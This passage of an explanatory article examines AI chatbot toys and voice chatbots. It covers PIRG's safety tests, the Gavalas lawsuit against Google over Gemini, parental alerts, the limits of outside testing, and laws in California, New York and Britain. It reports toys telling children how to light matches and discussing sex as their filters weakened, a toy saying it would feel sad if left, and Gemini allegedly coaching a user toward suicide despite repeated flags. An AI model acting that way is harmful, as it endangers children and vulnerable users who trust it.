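FoloToy's repair seems to have worked. By December, Kumma no longer explained how to light matches or discussed sexual kinks, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. PIRG tested the bear again in 2026 and found that it cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026).

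### Why the listener stays quiet

OpenAI and FoloToy both acted after a published test rather than a family's complaint. In Call of Duty, only about one in five players reported the abuse that software had found, even though players know the rules and several people may hear the same remark. Reports are probably rarer still with a toy, whose only listener may be three years old.

Young children have little reason to doubt what a friendly toy tells them. The *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) from Fairplay, a US child advocacy group, argues that they may come to trust an AI as they trust the adults who look after them. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media, which reviews media and technology for families, told CapRadio (2026) that "magical thinking" is normal and healthy in children under six. But a child playing with an ordinary toy invents both sides of the conversation, while an AI toy produces its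 own replies.

Attachment to a toy gives a child another reason to keep quiet. The Miko 3 told a PIRG researcher that it would feel very sad if the researcher went away. A child who believes this may feel that complaining would hurt a friend or get the toy taken away.

Harmful answers from a toy also don't sound like abuse. Kumma explained in a cheerful voice how to light a match and included safety advice, much as a patient adult might. A child could recognise a shouted insult as wrong but mistake these instructions for help.

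A parent in the room can hear a toy's loudspeaker, but not a game played through headphones. Even so, a parent who passed the door early in one of Kumma's worst conversations might have heard only harmless chat.

Transcripts like Curio's let parents check conversations afterward, but few will read them all. An hour of conversation at 150 words a minute produces 9,000 words, which take about 38 minutes to read at 240 words a minute. A parent who reads only the first page each evening would miss the late part of the session, where Kumma's safeguards failed.

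### The lawsuit over Gemini's voice

Adults can also trust a voice too much to report it. Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old from Florida, killed himself on October 2, 2025. His father sued Google the following March, alleging that its Gemini chatbot had drawn Gavalas into a fabricated war and then coached him through his death, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Google Gemini Chatbot Urged Florida Man to End His Life*.

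Fortune (2026) reported that Gavalas spoke to a version of Gemini with a synthetic voice. His family claims that Gemini's tone shifted after he started using Gemini Live, Google's voice product. The Decoder adds that he upgraded to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a feature that detects and responds to emotion in a user's voice.

It is harder to say how much the voice contributed. The Decoder dates the escalation to the period after both changes, so the new model could have been responsible instead. Its account also draws on chat transcripts, which don't show how much of the two-month relationship took place in speech.

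These are allegations in a lawsuit, not findings by a court. Google replied that it designs Gemini not to encourage real-world violence or suggest self-harm, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Gemini Accused of Coaching Florida Man to Suicide*.

The family's lawyer said Gavalas believed Gemini was sentient, and the chatbot reportedly called him its husband. Someone in that state of mind would have seen nothing to report. The surviving transcripts were good evidence of what Gemini had said, but no one acted on them until after his death.

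According to AI Law Wiki's *Gavalas v Google LLC*, the complaint alleges that Gavalas's account triggered 38 "sensitive query" flags related to self-harm and violence, and that Google never intervened. This is the most important allegation for oversight because, if it is true, Google's software detected the danger repeatedly and the failure came afterwards. It is unclear from the allegation whether any person saw the flags, or whether Google had designed them to reach one.

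### Alerting somebody else

If the listener won't report a problem, software could alert someone who will. None of the toys PIRG tested in 2025 could automatically tell a parent that a conversation had turned to a worrying subject. OpenAI may notify parents when a teenager using ChatGPT Voice seems at risk of self-harm. A California law signed in September 2026 requires chatbot operators to alert parents if the chatbot detects a threat of self-harm, according to Lecher (2026), in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*.

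Companies will have to decide how certain the software must be before it sends an alert. If one in 1,000 conversations with teenagers involved a real threat of self-harm, a detector that caught 90 percent of those and wrongly flagged 1 percent of the rest would send about 11 false alerts for every real one. A false alert could start a useful conversation, but it could also reveal something private to a parent the teenager fears.

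The duty to alert parents is also narrow. Kumma's instructions for lighting matches wouldn't trigger an alert because they involved no threat of self-harm. The rule also wouldn't help an adult like Gavalas. A company could let adults name a trusted contact in advance, but someone who comes to believe others are plotting against him might remove that contact.

For adults, the operator may be the only party able to respond. It could start with a crisis message, then have trained staff review accounts with repeated flags. Even if the detector often made mistakes, someone with 38 flags would be a far stronger candidate for review than someone with one.

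There is little public evidence on how accurately companies detect distress in speech. California's SB 243, a 2025 law on companion chatbots, requires operators to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services. That number would rise if more users were in distress, the service grew, or its detector became more sensitive. It also doesn't show how many people in danger received no referral.

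### Testing from outside

Outside testers can find faults without waiting for a child to complain, and they have continued to find serious ones. PIRG tested seven chatbot toys for its November 2026 report. Daily Voice reported that two of them, a stuffed panda from GoLabs and a plastic bunny from Alilo, talked explicitly about sex and explained where to look for knives and other hazards. Their filters became less reliable as conversations went on, as Kumma's had a year earlier.

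PIRG had also found the Alilo bunny giving explicit answers in 2025. That December, the company said it was conducting a rigorous review, but the fault was still there eleven months later. Publishing a test result doesn't guarantee a repair. FoloToy may have moved faster because it briefly lost its supplier and its sales.

The testers also found privacy problems that a child would be unlikely to notice. In 2025, Kumma's setup required an unsecured Wi-Fi hotspot, which in theory could have exposed its data to someone nearby. In 2026, a robotic pet from Ropet photographed a researcher while in a mode that was supposed to prevent new photos.

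Long conversations make this kind of testing slow. The table shows how much testing is needed for a 95 percent chance of finding a fault, if each conversation lasts half an hour and is independent of the others.

| Conversations that go wrong | Conversations needed | Hours of talking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 5 | 14 | 7 |
| 1 in 20 | 59 | 30 |
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 150 |

A small charity could manage seven hours of testing per toy but would struggle with 150. It would probably miss a fault that occurred once in 100 long conversations, even though a toy used by thousands of children would produce that fault every day. Software that simulates a child could hold many more conversations, but testers would need to check that it talks like a real child.

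The number of products is also growing. Da Costa reports in *20+ “Kids” Toys Actually Run on Adult-Grade ChatGPT* that PIRG found more than 20 toys that used OpenAI's models. PIRG's researchers built their own teddy bear chatbots in 15 minutes, and the big AI companies asked developers for little more than an email address and a credit card. A suspended toy maker might get around such checks by opening a new account.

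Retailers can block a toy's sale more effectively than they can fix the toy. On November 23, 2026, more than 150 child safety groups and experts asked Amazon and eBay to stop selling chatbot toys for children. By early December, Amazon had removed toys from at least eight brands and said that sellers of AI toys now needed advance approval (Giella, 2026, *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns*). *Amazon Removing AI-Powered Toys After Series of "Chucky"-Like Incidents* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that the removals followed tests by PIRG and NBC News, which had gotten a plush cat to describe historical atrocities in graphic detail.

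Amazon's response was broad but incomplete. It removed Miko's toys, although PIRG had found that the Miko 3 had improved. Fairplay said that Amazon had missed a few other AI toys and complained that it hadn't explained how it would approve toys in future. A useful approval process would test toys in long conversations and retest them whenever the maker changed the model.

### What the law covers

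Speaking aloud doesn't exempt a chatbot from SB 243. Whether it counts as a companion chatbot under the law depends partly on whether it can sustain a relationship with the user over several conversations. Operators must maintain and publish a protocol for preventing suicide and self-harm content, which includes referring users to crisis services. Plaintiffs can recover their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

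Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* summarises SB 243's exemption as covering stand-alone devices such as voice-activated assistants. But the text in LegiScan's *Bill Text* also requires that the device not sustain a relationship across conversations or produce output likely to elicit an emotional response. The exemption would therefore cover a speaker that sets timers, but probably not a toy bear that introduces itself as a child's best friend.

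General-purpose chatbots are a harder case. An analysis for the California Legislature contrasted products marketed as companions with general-use models such as ChatGPT and Gemini. But people can form the same kind of relationship with a general-use model, as Gavalas's family says he did. A rule based on how people foreseeably use a product could cover general-use models that a rule based on marketing would miss.

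California and New York have gone further by banning toys that contain companion chatbots. California's ban on making and selling them for children under 16 runs from January 1, 2027, until the start of 2031. New York's ban covers toys for children aged 12 and under and lasts five years from February 22, 2027. These bans don't depend on anyone detecting a harmful remark, but they also keep safe toys off the market and don't stop a child from talking to a similar chatbot on a parent's phone.

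The California ban uses the same idea of a sustained relationship, according to CalMatters' *SB 867* (2026). A manufacturer might therefore argue that a toy with no memory isn't a companion. The argument would be weak for a toy sold as a best friend, but it might work for a talking encyclopedia, even though that toy could still tell a child where to find matches.

Britain's Online Safety Act, as passed in 2023, regulates content that users share with each other but exempts "one-to-one live aural communications", which essentially means live voice calls between two users. The Act's duties can therefore cover a threat made in a group voice channel but not the same threat made in a private call.

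That exemption fits a talking chatbot poorly because a company's own chatbot isn't one of its users. But for the same reason, what the chatbot says to a user in private generally isn't content that one user shares with another, so the Act's main duties may not cover it anyway. A chatbot service can still come under the Act if, for example, it searches the web for users or lets them share what the chatbot produces.

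The British campaigner J. Paul Wright told Newsweek in December 2026 that the government had the power to act on toys but had not yet used it.
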